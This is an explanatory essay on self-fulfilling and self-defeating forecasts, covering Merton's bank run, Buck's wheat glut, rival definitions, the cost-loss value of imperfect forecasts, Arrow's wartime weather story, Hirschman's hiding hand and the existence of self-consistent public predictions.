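# Self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions in planning and decision making

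## How a forecast can change what it predicts

A forecast, or prediction, is a statement of what will happen, usually with a number or a probability attached. Governments, firms and households use forecasts to decide what to build, plant and insure against. In astronomy, a forecast does not affect the event it predicts. As Merton (1948) observed in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

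In banking, farming, elections and war, the people whose actions decide the outcome may hear a forecast beforehand and act differently because of it. Some forecasts come true only because people heard them, and others fail for the same reason. The economist Oskar Morgenstern was worried about this problem in business cycle forecasts by 1928. Sociologists and philosophers of science took it up later, and they still disagree about how to define it.

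### A bank and a wheat harvest

Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, illustrated self-fulfilling predictions with an invented bank. In his example, set in 1932, the Last National Bank is financially sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. No bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so the bank fails once enough of them believe the rumour and ask for their money. Merton was firm that it would otherwise have survived for years.

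In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) breaks a bank run into steps. The first depositor believes the bank is insolvent and withdraws. The second sees the withdrawal, takes it as a sign of insolvency, and withdraws too. The third has two withdrawals as evidence. Each withdrawal makes the next more likely, so a baseless rumour can empty a solvent bank.

The second case, by contrast, is a self-defeating forecast. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, quotes it from a 1963 paper by the philosopher Roger Buck. An agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and switch to other crops. So many switch that the glut never happens, and the price may even rise a little.

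The bank rumour was a self-fulfilling forecast, one that helps to bring about the outcome it predicts. The wheat forecast was self-defeating, because it helped to prevent the outcome it predicted. Neither would have had any effect if it had stayed private, meaning that nobody able to affect the outcome knew of it. A forecast is public once even a few such people know of it. In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen describe a court that uses a statistical tool to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The tool rates him high-risk, the court imprisons him, and he later commits further crimes, mainly because of what prison did to him. The forecast affected the outcome because the court acted on it, even though no newspaper printed it.

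Whether a forecast works like the bank rumour or like the wheat forecast depends on how people respond to it. Suppose that wheat would sell at $4 a bushel if nobody published a forecast. If an economist publishes a forecast of $4, enough growers switch away from wheat that it sells at $6. If she publishes $6 instead, they keep growing wheat, perhaps plant more, and it sells at $4 or less. The response function, written R(F), gives the value or probability that the outcome takes after forecast F is published, so in this example R($4) is $6. A forecast somewhere between $4 and $6 may stay correct after the growers react to it, depending on the shape of the function. Economists have used this function since 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about public prediction; Harel calls it the reaction function.

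The whole response function can't be observed, because each harvest yields only one forecast and one price, so the rest has to be estimated. The function can also be steeper for one forecaster than for another, even when both make the same prediction. Van Basshuysen, in *Performative Power in Science*, points out that his own prediction of a bank collapse would very probably have no effect, while the same prediction from an influential economic think tank, spread by the news and social media, might have large effects. He attributes the difference to how many people a forecast reaches, how far they accept it, and how much it matters to them.

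### Forecasts, targets, plans and promises

Several other kinds of statement about the future look like forecasts but work differently. One is a target, which is a level that somebody wants to reach. A hospital can set a target of four weeks for its waiting list while forecasting six, without contradiction. If the wait turns out to be six weeks, the hospital has missed its target, but its forecast was correct.

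A plan is a set of actions that somebody intends to take, and it is harder to distinguish from a forecast when people predict their own conduct. On one view, a person deciding what to do should treat the choice as hers to make, so she should think about which option is right, not which one she will probably take. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) presents this view but objects that it seems to go too far. People know that they procrastinate, lose their tempers and misjudge things, and managing such habits responsibly often means predicting them. A student may plan to finish her thesis on Friday, forecast that she will finish the following Tuesday, and book the printer for Wednesday. She needs both the plan and the forecast, and she would be worse off if she confused them.

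Promises differ from forecasts in how they take effect. *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe, 2018) draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that some utterances do something as well as describe something. Saying "I promise" in the right setting is itself the act of promising, whereas saying "the bank will fail" can cause the failure only if depositors hear it and withdraw their money. When a central bank announces that interest rates will stay low through next year, listeners may take this as a forecast or a commitment, and the central bank may accept either reading. The announcement works as a promise if it comes true because the central bank felt bound by it, and as a partly self-fulfilling forecast if it comes true because firms borrowed and invested in response.

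### Telling a self-defeating forecast from a wrong one

The price of wheat can hold up after a forecast of a glut for reasons unrelated to the forecast. The economist may have miscounted the acreage, so that no glut was ever coming, or she may have counted correctly and hail later flattened the crop. These cases differ from Buck's in what the price would have done if she had not published the forecast. It would still have held up after the miscount or the hail, but it would have fallen in Buck's case.

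The same comparison shows whether a true forecast was self-fulfilling. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* opens by defining a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that somehow brings about its own truth, not one that merely turns out true. If Merton's bank had already been bankrupt on the Tuesday, the rumour would have been accurate and the queue would only have hastened the bank's collapse.

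Biggs turns the comparison into a test. When a teacher believes that a pupil is gifted and the pupil then does well, the test is whether the same pupil would have done worse if the teacher had believed otherwise. If so, the belief was producing his results. If he would have done just as well, it was only tracking his ability. The people involved cannot easily tell which is happening, because either way the teacher expected success and saw it. Merton noticed the same problem when he wrote that a prophet will cite the collapse as proof he was right all along. Track records can therefore be misleading evidence. Researchers can sometimes run the test as an experiment. In a 1968 study, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson picked pupils at random, told their teachers that these children had unusual potential, and compared them with their classmates at the end of the year. Nobody can run such an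 experiment on a single bank or a single harvest, so researchers have to judge what would otherwise have happened.

### Gloomy forecasts can go either way

When people act to protect themselves from a predicted harm, they may help to prevent it or help to cause it. Depositors who hear Merton's rumour withdraw their savings, which takes away the cash that the bank needs to survive. In Buck's example, some growers respond to the forecast of a glut by giving up wheat, and the surplus shrinks as a result.

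Merton's other examples are self-fulfilling predictions of bad outcomes. A student who is sure he will fail worries instead of studying, and fails. Two nations convinced that war is inevitable arm against each other until war does become inevitable. But fear of failing could just as well make a different student study harder, and the same forecast would then be self-defeating.

In Harel's own example, a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. She publishes, the world believes her, and an engineer who refuses to give up invents a device that prevents the collision. Merton held that forecasts change what they predict only in human affairs. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum disputed this, Buck defended it, and Grünbaum (1963) replied in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*. The asteroid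 example suggests that both sides were partly right, since the prediction comes from physics and concerns a rock, yet it fails only because somebody understood it and acted. Harel concludes that the phenomenon requires agents, and that these need not be human or the subject of the prediction.

Optimistic forecasts also vary in their effects, and the same forecast can be self-fulfilling for a while but false over a longer period. Biggs discusses the scheme that Charles Ponzi ran in Boston after the First World War, which came to promise investors a 50 percent return in 45 days. The business behind it did not exist. Ponzi paid early investors with money from later ones, so for a while the belief in high returns produced those returns. Then the scheme collapsed, as such schemes eventually do.

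### The dispute over the definition

Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that then makes the false idea come true. He mentioned its opposite, which he called the suicidal prophecy, only in a footnote. The definition fits his bank example, but the word "false" is a problem in other cases. Biggs gives the example of police who believe an unruly crowd is violent and attack it, after which the crowd fights back. There may be no fact about what the crowd was "really" like before the police arrived, so their belief may not have been false at the outset. But if they had held back, the crowd would have dispersed peacefully. Biggs therefore speaks of beliefs that are false or arbitrary. A belief is arbitrary if a different belief could have taken its place and led to a different result.

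Buck's 1963 paper gave philosophers a stricter account to argue over. He wrote of "reflexive predictions", a term covering both the self-fulfilling and the self-defeating kind, and as Harel reports it he set four conditions:

1. The prediction would have had a different truth-value (true instead of false, or the reverse) had it been private instead of public, or public instead of private.
2. Its being public or private was causally necessary for the people involved to hold the beliefs that moved them.
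3. People believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so had they heard it.
4. Something about its publication, or about the effects of publication, was abnormal, or at least came as a surprise to the predictor or to whoever calls the prediction reflexive.

The fourth condition is meant to exclude predictions whose publicity is part of the normal circumstances. Grünbaum disagreed with Buck on other matters but thought this condition perceptive and sound.

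In 1973, George Romanos replaced the whole list of conditions with a single one, that how someone formulates and disseminates the prediction must be a causal factor in its coming out true or false. Mary Vetterling accepted this in 1976 but dropped the part about formulation, so that only dissemination had to be a causal factor. Neither version depends on what anybody believed.

*A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) argues that the condition is too strict in one respect. Kopec reads Romanos as saying that dissemination must suffice to settle the outcome, which rules out every case where chance plays any part. His counterexample is an election between Smith and Jones. Smith leads by nine votes among people who have made up their minds, and ten more voters will each toss a coin, heads for Smith and tails for Jones. If nobody publishes a forecast, Jones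 wins only if all ten coins land tails, a chance of 1 in 1,024. If an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, 18 people who had not meant to vote turn out for him. Jones then leads by nine and loses only if all ten coins land heads. The announcement raises his chances from about 0.1% to about 99.9%, but it is not self-fulfilling under the older definition because it does not guarantee that he wins.

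Kopec defined a wider class of weakly reflexive predictions, in which disseminating the prediction raises or lowers the probability of the predicted event. The effect is then a matter of degree, and cases where publication is certain to reverse the outcome are the extreme. Kopec also counted some actions as dissemination. For example, putting a new pupil in the reading group for weak readers signals to anyone who knows the group's purpose that the child is expected to do badly.

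Lowe found a case that the probability version handles poorly. One economic hypothesis predicts that people asked to contribute to a shared good will contribute nothing. When Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames tested it in 1981, most groups gave between 40 and 60 percent of their resources, but economics graduate students gave about 20 percent. Researchers still argue over whether studying economics makes people less generous or less generous people choose economics. Lowe asks his readers to imagine a cleaner experiment, in which participants who hear the prediction of zero give 20 percent and the others give 50. Hearing the prediction has moved behaviour much closer to zero, but the prediction is still false, and the chance that everyone will give exactly nothing has barely changed. Kopec's measure depends only on that chance, so it shows almost no effect.

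Harel argues that the accounts of Romanos, Vetterling and Kopec leave out the essential thing, which is that somebody believes the prediction and reacts to it. In his example, a scientist's theory predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear in some period. Unpublished, the prediction would have been too high. But the scientist publishes it in a journal, and newspaper editors report on it because they think their readers would enjoy it, perhaps because he is famous or the subject is in fashion. The editors neither believe nor disbelieve the number, and may not even understand it. Their reports also count as newspaper reports about a scientific article, and they bring the total up to the predicted figure.

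Romanos, Vetterling and Kopec count this as a self-fulfilling prediction, since publishing it made it true. Buck's third condition excludes it, because nobody believed the prediction and acted on it. Harel excludes it for the same reason. He calls a theory self-defeating only if its predictions were true in an earlier period and false in a later one. In the later period, the relevant people must believe the prediction, that belief must explain what they do, and what they do must be enough to make the prediction false. His definition of a self-fulfilling theory swaps true and false. In the wheat example, the economist tests her theory in private and finds it reliable, then publishes it, and it stops working once growers believe it.

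Harel distrusts definitions that depend on what would have happened had the forecast stayed private, because nobody can observe that. Harel therefore compares two periods, since anyone with the data can check whether a theory worked before people believed it. This check is useful to a scientist who suspects that her theory is defeating itself, but it is less successful as a replacement for the unobservable comparison. Other things change between one harvest and the next, and claiming that the growers' belief "explains" their switch, or that the switch was enough to falsify the forecast, already implies something about what would have happened without that belief or switch. One-off events may also have no earlier period to check.

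From here on, a forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing or using it causes the predicted outcome or makes it more likely, and self-defeating if publishing or using it prevents that outcome or makes it less likely. A forecast of a quantity, such as a price or a contribution, is self-fulfilling if publishing or using it brings the quantity closer to the forecast, and self-defeating if it moves the quantity further away, which covers Lowe's case. This is essentially Kopec's definition, with "use" added to cover the court and its risk score. Adding "use" also addresses Harel's point against Buck that a theory can be in print for years without being believed, and start to have effects only when people change their minds about it.

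The definition does not require people to believe the forecast, because people often act on forecasts they doubt. A town that hears of a 5% chance of flooding may raise its levee while expecting a dry year. A depositor who thinks the rumour is probably false may still join the queue, since she could lose her savings if she is wrong, and queuing takes only a morning. Without a belief requirement, the definition also covers the newspaper example, which is strange to call a self-fulfilling forecast. But anyone who needed to know the number of reports would have had to take it into account. Harel calls the rival definitions unsuited to his purpose, which is to find out how people's reactions affect scientific theories, but he does not call them wrong.

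The definition used here also omits Buck's requirement of surprise and Biggs's condition that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is happening. Biggs includes this condition to exclude conventions such as driving on the left, which British drivers follow knowing that they do so because everyone else does. But a government that issues a storm warning expects people to leave the coast, and the people who leave know why. A definition that required misunderstanding would exclude such warnings, along with much of what planners do with forecasts.

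Probabilistic forecasts need extra care, and Kopec left them for later work. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing this year. A newspaper puts the chance at 60%, depositors panic, and the actual chance rises to 95%. The forecast is self-fulfilling because it makes failure far more likely, but its 60% figure is inaccurate both before and after publication.

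## Why planners use forecasts they expect to be wrong

An inaccurate forecast can still affect what people do, and planners sometimes ask for forecasts they already know to be poor. The best-known story comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who shared the 1972 Nobel prize and had served as a weather officer in the US Army Air Forces during the Second World War.

Mike Norman Economics' *Lars Syll — Why economic forecasting is such a worthless waste of time* (2014) quotes an essay that Arrow wrote for the collection *Eminent Economists*. Arrow recalled that some of his colleagues had the job of forecasting the weather for the following month. The statisticians among them checked the forecasts against the actual weather and found that they did no better than chance. The forecasters accepted this and asked to stop. The reply, as Arrow remembered it, was that the Commanding General was "well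 aware that the forecasts are no good" but "needs them for planning purposes".

The biographical entry *Arrow, Kenneth Joseph (born 1921)* gives a slightly different account. The group's main task was to predict the number of rainy days in air combat areas a month ahead. The young statisticians wrote to the general themselves and proposed disbanding the group. The answer took six months, and the group survived. Another biographical sketch, *Kenneth J. Arrow* (1986), says the statisticians used the historical average for the date as their benchmark. Arrow checked forecasts and never made them, according to the summary of an interview with him in WW2 Online's *Early Life*.

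Arrow thought the story showed how unwilling people are to face uncertainty. But the general faced it, at least in his reply, when he agreed that the forecasts were no good. He didn't explain how they could help anyone plan. There are several possible explanations, and each makes a different kind of error acceptable.

### Warnings that are usually false can still save money

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three things people may mean by a good forecast. The first is consistency, or how closely the forecast matches what the forecaster thinks. If she believes the chance of rain is 30% but announces 60% to be on the safe side, her forecast is inconsistent. The second is quality, or accuracy, which is how closely forecasts match what happens. The third is value, the benefit people get from using the forecast to make decisions.

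Meteorologists use the cost-loss model to show that a forecast's value can depend on more than its accuracy. Suppose it costs a fruit grower $10 to heat her orchard for a night, and frost destroys $100 of fruit if the orchard is unheated. If frost comes on 5% of nights, she loses an average of $5 a night by never heating and spends $10 a night by always heating. Without a forecast, her best policy is therefore never to heat.

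Now suppose that she receives frost warnings and heats whenever there is one. The warnings catch 60% of frosts, but they also come on 5% of the nights without frost. Over 2,000 nights, this is what she pays:

| | Nights | Cost per night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, then frost | 60 | $10 | $600 |
| Warning, no frost | 95 | $10 | $950 |
| No warning, but frost | 40 | $100 | $4,000 |
| No warning, no frost | 1,805 | $0 | $0 |
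| All nights | 2,000 | | $5,550 |

Her average cost falls from $5 a night to about $2.78. Yet 95 of the 155 warnings, or 61%, are false.

She saves money overall because a false alarm wastes only $10, while heeding a true warning saves her $90. She would gain as long as there were fewer than nine false warnings for every true one. More generally, *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, explains that someone with a probability forecast should take protective action whenever the probability of the event is greater than the cost of protection divided by the loss. For the grower this ratio is 10%. After a warning, her chance of frost is 60 in 155, or 39%, so she should heat, even though frost probably won't come.

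The warnings are right on 1,865 of the 2,000 nights, or 93%. A forecaster who never predicted frost would be right on 95% of nights but no use to her. The same thing happened with real forecasts in 1884, when Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of his experimental tornado forecasts, which Murphy revisited over a century later. Finley's forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. The geologist G. K. Gilbert soon pointed out that never forecasting a tornado would have scored 98.2%. But Finley had correctly predicted 28 of 51 tornadoes, with 72 false alarms, so anyone who could take shelter easily was better off listening to him.

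The value of a forecast also depends on who uses it. If a neighbour's heaters cost $50 a night, he should ignore the same warnings, since it is not worth spending $50 to prevent a 39% chance of losing $100. This is why Granger and Machina, in *Forecasting and Decision Theory*, derive their measures of forecast error from the user's decision problem instead of applying one measure to everybody.

To compare forecasts across users, meteorologists rate their value on a scale where 0 means no better than the best fixed policy and 1 means as good as perfect foresight. With perfect foresight, the grower would heat only on the 5% of nights with frost, at an average cost of $0.50 a night, so a forecast could save her at most $4.50 a night. Her warnings save about $2.22, so their value is about 0.49. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, warns that people can get less value in practice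 if conditions change or if they chose when to act based on too few past cases. The model also leaves out any loss of trust in the forecaster caused by false alarms.

### A forecast with no skill has no such value

In the cost-loss model, a forecast can be worth using despite many false alarms and missed events, but it must have some skill, meaning that a warning is more likely when the event is coming than when it isn't.

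To see why, suppose that warnings come on a fraction q of nights regardless of the weather. Write C for the cost of protection, L for the loss, and p for the probability of the event. Someone who obeys the warnings pays C on the fraction q of nights, and on the rest she risks L with probability p:

average cost = q × C + (1 − q) × p × L

The expected cost of obeying skill-free warnings is a weighted average of C, the cost of always protecting, and p × L, the cost of never protecting. So whatever q is, obeying them never costs less than the better of these two fixed policies, and usually costs more. If the grower got random warnings as often as she got the real ones, on 7.75% of nights, and obeyed them, she would pay $5.39 on average, more than if she had ignored them.

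ECMWF's *Decisions decisions* therefore advises users to follow a fixed policy, based on how often the event usually happens, if a forecast's value is below zero. For the general, that would have meant looking up how many rainy days each region usually had in that month. These averages were already available because the statisticians had used them as their benchmark.

The general could still defend using the forecasts, because a test that found no difference from chance may have missed a small one, especially if it covered only a few months. Even slightly skilful forecasts are valuable to some users. *Predictability and economic value* calculates a forecast's value from the share of events that the warnings catch and the share of quiet days on which warnings are issued. If the user's ratio of cost to loss equals the probability of the event, the formula reduces to the first share minus the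 second. Such a user is undecided between always and never protecting, so any real information helps her. But this defence works only if the forecasts were slightly better than the statisticians thought, and the general's reply accepted that they were not.

### Planning for an error of known size

People can also plan around a forecast's errors if they know what those errors are usually like. The simplest case is a constant bias. If a sales department always forecasts 20% more than the company sells, the factory manager can correct each forecast by cutting it by a sixth.

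A planner cannot correct random errors in this way, but can prepare for them. Suppose a clinic ordering flu vaccine forecasts that 1,000 patients will come. In past seasons, its forecasts have been 200 too high, 100 too high, exactly right, 100 too low and 200 too low equally often. Each unused dose wastes $10, and each patient who finds no vaccine left costs the clinic $35 in lost fees and a second appointment. If the clinic orders 1,000 doses, it loses $2,700 on average. If it orders 1,100, it wastes more vaccine but turns fewer patients away, and its average loss falls to $1,900. If it orders 1,200, its average loss rises to $2,000.

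The manager should therefore order 1,100 doses while still expecting 1,000 patients. Someone who saw only her order might think she was forecasting 1,100 patients or, after 1,000 came, that she had been too optimistic. If vaccine were expensive and a second appointment cheap, she should order fewer doses than the number of patients she expected.

The sum also shows that she should never pay more than $1,900 a season for a better forecast, because even a perfect one would save the clinic only that much. *The Efficient Use of an Imperfect Forecast*, an early paper in management science, follows the same order: it starts from the probability distribution of the forecast's error, finds the best strategy given that distribution, and then calculates what the forecast is worth.

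Holt (1960), in *Forecasting Requirements from the Business Standpoint*, observed that holding extra stock can be so cheap that a firm has little need for accurate forecasts. He reported that several studies of industrial operations tended to favour crude, cheap forecasts, and he suggested that firms should perhaps work on their decisions before their forecasts. But he complained that forecasts rarely came with an estimate of their probable error, which planners need to decide how much extra stock to hold.

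Holt also tolerated error because plans can change. He described a factory that had to set its production and workforce each month. He and his colleagues had calculated the rules that would minimize its costs, including those of hiring, layoffs, overtime, storage and running out of stock. In the rule for current production, the forecast of orders for the fourth month had only a tenth of the weight of the forecast for the first. In the rule for employment, the weight didn't fall that far until the ninth month, because hiring and firing are slow and expensive. A bad forecast for next winter therefore hardly affected production this month. By next winter the managers would have a newer forecast, and the rules would correct any earlier mistakes once they showed up as too much or too little stock.

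Unlike the clinic, Holt's factory was assumed to have costs that rose with the square of each deviation, so its managers needed only the average of the orders they might receive. They had no reason to add a margin to the forecast itself. A planner should depart from her central forecast when an error in one direction is worse than an equal error in the other.

All of this assumes that past errors are a good guide to future ones. Makridakis and Taleb (2009), in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, argue that they often are not, though they accept the assumption for simple questions about the weather. In Amsterdam, rain fell on 50.6% of days between 1971 and 2008. Predicting that each day would be like the day before was right 69.4% of the time, and the errors were distributed almost exactly as expected in theory. But between 1900 and 2007 the Dow Jones index made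 184 daily moves of more than four standard deviations, compared with about two expected under a normal distribution. The typical daily move also varied, from 0.65% in the 1960s to 1.85% in the 1930s. An investor who based her reserves on the 1960s figure would have about a third of what she needed in a decade like the 1930s. Makridakis and Taleb attribute this partly to people's ability to influence prices and their tendency to overreact to news. Past errors may therefore be least reliable where forecasts affect outcomes.

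The general's forecasts were of rain, so he could have known how large their errors usually were. But he could still have planned more easily without them. Suppose the predicted number of rainy days varied as much as the real number but was unrelated to it. The typical error (root mean square) would then be about 41% larger than if he had assumed an average month every time, and he would have needed a larger margin of fuel, crews and spare days.

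### One number for every department

A better defence of the general is that his staff needed to plan for the same month. Suppose a bicycle company has one workshop that makes frames and another that makes pairs of wheels. The frame workshop expects orders for 1,000 bicycles and the wheel workshop expects 600, so the company ends up with 600 bicycles and 400 frames it can't sell. If both had assumed 800, it would have had 800 bicycles to sell. If 1,000 customers then came, the shared forecast would have been wrong and the frame workshop's own forecast exactly right, but the company would still have sold 200 more bicycles by using the shared one.

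Holt wrote that in business forecasting generally, it may matter more that all departments use the same forecast than that the forecast is accurate. An air force has a similar need for a shared forecast. If supply officers prepare for a dry month and operations staff for a wet one, bombs may arrive at airfields whose crews are on leave.

This reason justifies using almost any forecast, even one with no skill, provided that everyone uses the same one and that a mismatch between departments would do more harm than the error. But it only requires a shared assumption, which doesn't have to come from a forecasting unit. The general could have told everyone to plan for an average month. That would have coordinated his staff just as well, with smaller errors, and freed the forecasters for other work.

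The forecasters may have had one advantage over a table of averages, because officers who would have argued with an arbitrary assumption might have accepted a figure from a weather unit. If so, the forecasts worked because officers trusted them more than they deserved, and that trust would have been at risk once the statisticians' results became widely known.

Sharing a forecast has drawbacks too. If every department relies on the same forecast, they will all be wrong in the same direction at once, and none will have spare stock for another to use. Holt also noticed that companies tended to "adopt" a sales forecast at a meeting of senior managers, which made the figure partly a forecast, partly a plan and partly a commitment to carry out the plan. He thought that, strictly speaking, departments needed to agree on a plan, and that they agreed on forecasts only because the two were hard to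 separate. Once a forecast is also a commitment, nobody can tell from the number what the company expects, and the number may change how hard the sales staff work.

### Planning as rehearsal

In a speech in November 1957, President Eisenhower, a former general, repeated a saying he had heard long before in the Army: "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." He explained that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it won't happen the way people planned for it, but people who have planned are already used to thinking about the problem.

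Suppose a hospital plans for a train crash with 80 injured passengers. While working out the details, the staff discover that the blood store has only one key and that the surgeons' telephone list is two years old. They fix both problems. The following winter, a factory catches fire and 30 people arrive with burns. The hospital copes better because it planned for the train crash, even though that forecast was wrong in almost every detail.

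Scenario planning is a more formal version of this. Planners write several stories about the future and ask how each option would fare in each story. They don't have to believe that any one of the stories will come true. In a paper summarised by Makridakis and Taleb, George Wright and Paul Goodwin looked at how well the method helps people anticipate events when predictability is low. They suggest improving it by challenging planners' starting assumptions and by checking every option against every scenario for its flexibility, diversity and insurability.

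A port could use this check when deciding whether to build a new quay. Suppose a large quay would earn $90 million if trade doubled, earn $10 million if trade stayed level and lose $40 million if trade fell. In the same three cases, a small quay would earn $25 million, $20 million and $5 million. A small quay with the land next to it held in reserve would earn $70 million, earn $15 million and break even. A port that was sure trade would double should build the large quay. A port that isn't sure may prefer to build small and keep the land, because it would then do fairly well if trade doubled and avoid a loss if trade fell. The planners can reach this conclusion without agreeing on which scenario is most likely, although they need some idea of how seriously to take each one.

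A rehearsal is still useful when the forecast is wrong about what will happen, when, or on what scale, as long as the preparations help with what does happen. The hospital's new telephone list helped in the fire because surgeons were needed both then and in the rehearsed emergency. It would have helped less in a cyberattack that shut down the telephones. Rehearsing a single forecast is also risky, because people can become very good at responding to the wrong emergency. The general's staff might have learned something from planning for a wet month and then a dry one, but they would have learned more from months chosen to test them than from whatever number the forecasters sent.

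### Underestimating the difficulty

In *The Principle of the Hiding Hand* (1967), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that bad forecasts can be useful because some worthwhile projects begin only when their planners don't know how hard they will be. His main example was a paper mill at Karnaphuli, in what was then East Pakistan, which planners built to use the bamboo in nearby forests. Soon after the mill opened, the bamboo flowered and died, as it does once every few decades. The managers had to find other supplies, so they organised the collection of bamboo from villages across the region and began research into faster-growing plants. The mill ended up with more varied sources of raw material than its planners had intended.

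Hirschman argued that planners make two mistakes that cancel each other out. They underestimate the difficulties a project will meet, and they underestimate their own ability to solve problems, because nobody can foresee a creative solution. If they foresaw the difficulties but not the solutions, they would expect failure and turn down projects that would have succeeded. A forecast of failure can be self-fulfilling when it stops people from trying.

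This works only if planners underestimate the difficulties by roughly as much as they underestimate their own ingenuity. If they underestimate the difficulties and never find solutions, the project is a bad one that an honest forecast would have prevented.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2016) that this second outcome is much more common. They compared cost and benefit overruns in 2,062 projects, including dams, railways and bridges, whereas Hirschman had looked at only 11. If Hirschman was right, projects that cost more than expected should usually have made up for it with larger benefits than expected. In roughly four projects out of five, they didn't. On average, costs were higher than forecast and benefits were lower. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein saw this as a very large-scale example of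 the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how much money and time their own plans will take.

Flyvbjerg also published the test under his own name, and the journal *World Development* printed several replies in 2018. Lavagnon Ika, a professor of project management, called the test a straw man. He argued that Hirschman was writing about how people respond to trouble, which can't be measured by comparing costs and benefits with their forecasts. Philipp Lepenies objected that statistical testing was the wrong way to read Hirschman, who had wanted to change how people looked at projects. Flyvbjerg answered that the planning fallacy still explained the evidence better.

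The replies have a point about what the test measures. A bridge might be forecast to cost $100 million and bring benefits of $200 million, but actually cost $140 million and bring benefits of $190 million. It would count against Hirschman because the cost overran and the benefits fell short. Yet it would still be worth building, and the planners would have built it even with accurate forecasts. A tunnel might be forecast to cost $100 million and bring benefits of $110 million, but actually cost $150 million and bring benefits of $170 million because the engineers find a way to carry freight as well. If the planners had forecast the cost accurately but not the benefits, they would not have built it. Hirschman had this kind of project in mind, and to identify one, a researcher has to know what the planners would have done with a better forecast. Neither overruns nor Hirschman's own case studies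 show that.

Still, the data seriously weaken the hiding hand as a reason for tolerating optimistic forecasts. If benefits usually fall short too, then somebody who relies on unforeseen ingenuity to rescue a project will usually be disappointed. The defenders have shown that Hirschman's mechanism may exist, but not that planners should count on it. The hiding hand can explain why some past projects turned out well, but nobody can adopt it as a policy, because a planner who knows that her estimate is too low already has a better one and can no longer benefit from ignorance. If she keeps the low figure to get the project approved, she is deceiving whoever is paying for it.

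### The illusion of control

Robin Hogarth and Spyros Makridakis raised a more general objection in *Forecasting and Planning* (1981). They reviewed psychological research on judgement and argued that the errors it had uncovered also affect people who forecast and plan for organisations. One of these errors is the illusion of control, people's tendency to believe that they can influence chance events. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, people who had chosen their own lottery tickets wanted about four times as much money to sell them as people who had been handed one, though every ticket had the same chance of winning.

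Planning on forecasts may have a similar effect. Someone who spends a month preparing schedules around a predicted nine rainy days may feel that the weather is under control. Hogarth and Makridakis also listed overconfidence, failing to look for evidence against one's own view, and gathering redundant information. Ten reports based on the same forecast can make a planner feel more certain than one report would, even though the others add nothing new.

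The objection matters most for the defences that don't depend on accuracy. A grower who uses frost warnings finds out every night whether she was right, and her losses will show if the warnings stop working. A company that uses a forecast to coordinate its workshops gets no such correction, because the forecast coordinates them whether or not it is accurate. People may then start to rely on the number for decisions that do require accuracy, such as how much stock to hold. Makridakis and Taleb report a similar worry from Makridakis, Hogarth and Anil Gaba. Managers who accept the limits of forecasting have to admit that they can't judge whether their decisions are correct, while those who believe in accurate forecasts have an illusion of control and are then surprised, often badly.

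Hogarth and Makridakis accepted that forecasting and planning serve many purposes, some of them unstated and often in conflict. They wanted organisations to identify these purposes and weigh them separately, rather than stop forecasting. For example, a sales manager may want a high forecast to motivate her staff, while the finance director wants a low one so that the company doesn't borrow too much, and a single number can't serve both purposes well. They also recommended sensitivity analysis, which means changing the forecast to see whether the decision changes. The general didn't need a forecast if he would have made the same plans for five rainy days as for fifteen, and otherwise he was choosing between plans using a forecast no better than chance.

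The general seems not to have shared the illusion, since he knew the forecasts were no good, but the officers who received them may not have known. A captain who read that his sector would have nine rainy days next month had no reason to think the figure was only for planning purposes, and he may have sent his crews on leave because of it.

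## Whether a published forecast can allow for its own effect

Unlike the general's forecasts of rain, a published forecast of the wheat price can change the outcome. An economist can try to allow for this. In the earlier example, a forecast of $4 led to a price of $6, so she might correct her forecast to $6. But that forecast leads to a price of $4, and correcting for that brings her back to her original forecast of $4.

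### An endless chain of reactions

In *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting"), Morgenstern (1928) concluded that forecasters could not escape this loop. He rejected the curves that the Harvard Economic Service used to forecast business conditions because he thought the economy too complex to follow regular patterns. His other objection would hold however well anyone understood the economy. He claimed that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in *Fortune Tellers*, Friedman's 2014 history of America's first economic forecasters).

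Morgenstern compared forecasting to the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. Holmes is fleeing Moriarty by train and can either stay on to Dover or get off at a station on the way. If Moriarty expects him at Dover, Holmes should get off early. But Moriarty can foresee that and get off early too, in which case Holmes should stay on, and so on without end. Morgenstern thought economic forecasters and the public were in the same position, and that having more than two people involved made the problem worse. If he was right, a public forecast of anything people can influence could come true only by luck.

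### A forecast that stays correct

The wheat example suggests that a published forecast can allow for its own effect. The price ends up above $4 when the economist forecasts $4, and below $6 when she forecasts $6. If the price changes smoothly as she raises her forecast from $4 to $6, it must equal the forecast at some point in between.

Grunberg and Modigliani turned this idea into a theorem in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). Herbert Simon published a similar proof for elections the same year and returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). They were looking for a self-consistent forecast, one that is correct after people have reacted to it. In terms of the response function R, this is an F for which F = R(F). The theorem guarantees that at least one exists if R is bounded, meaning that the outcome stays between some lowest and highest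 value, and continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

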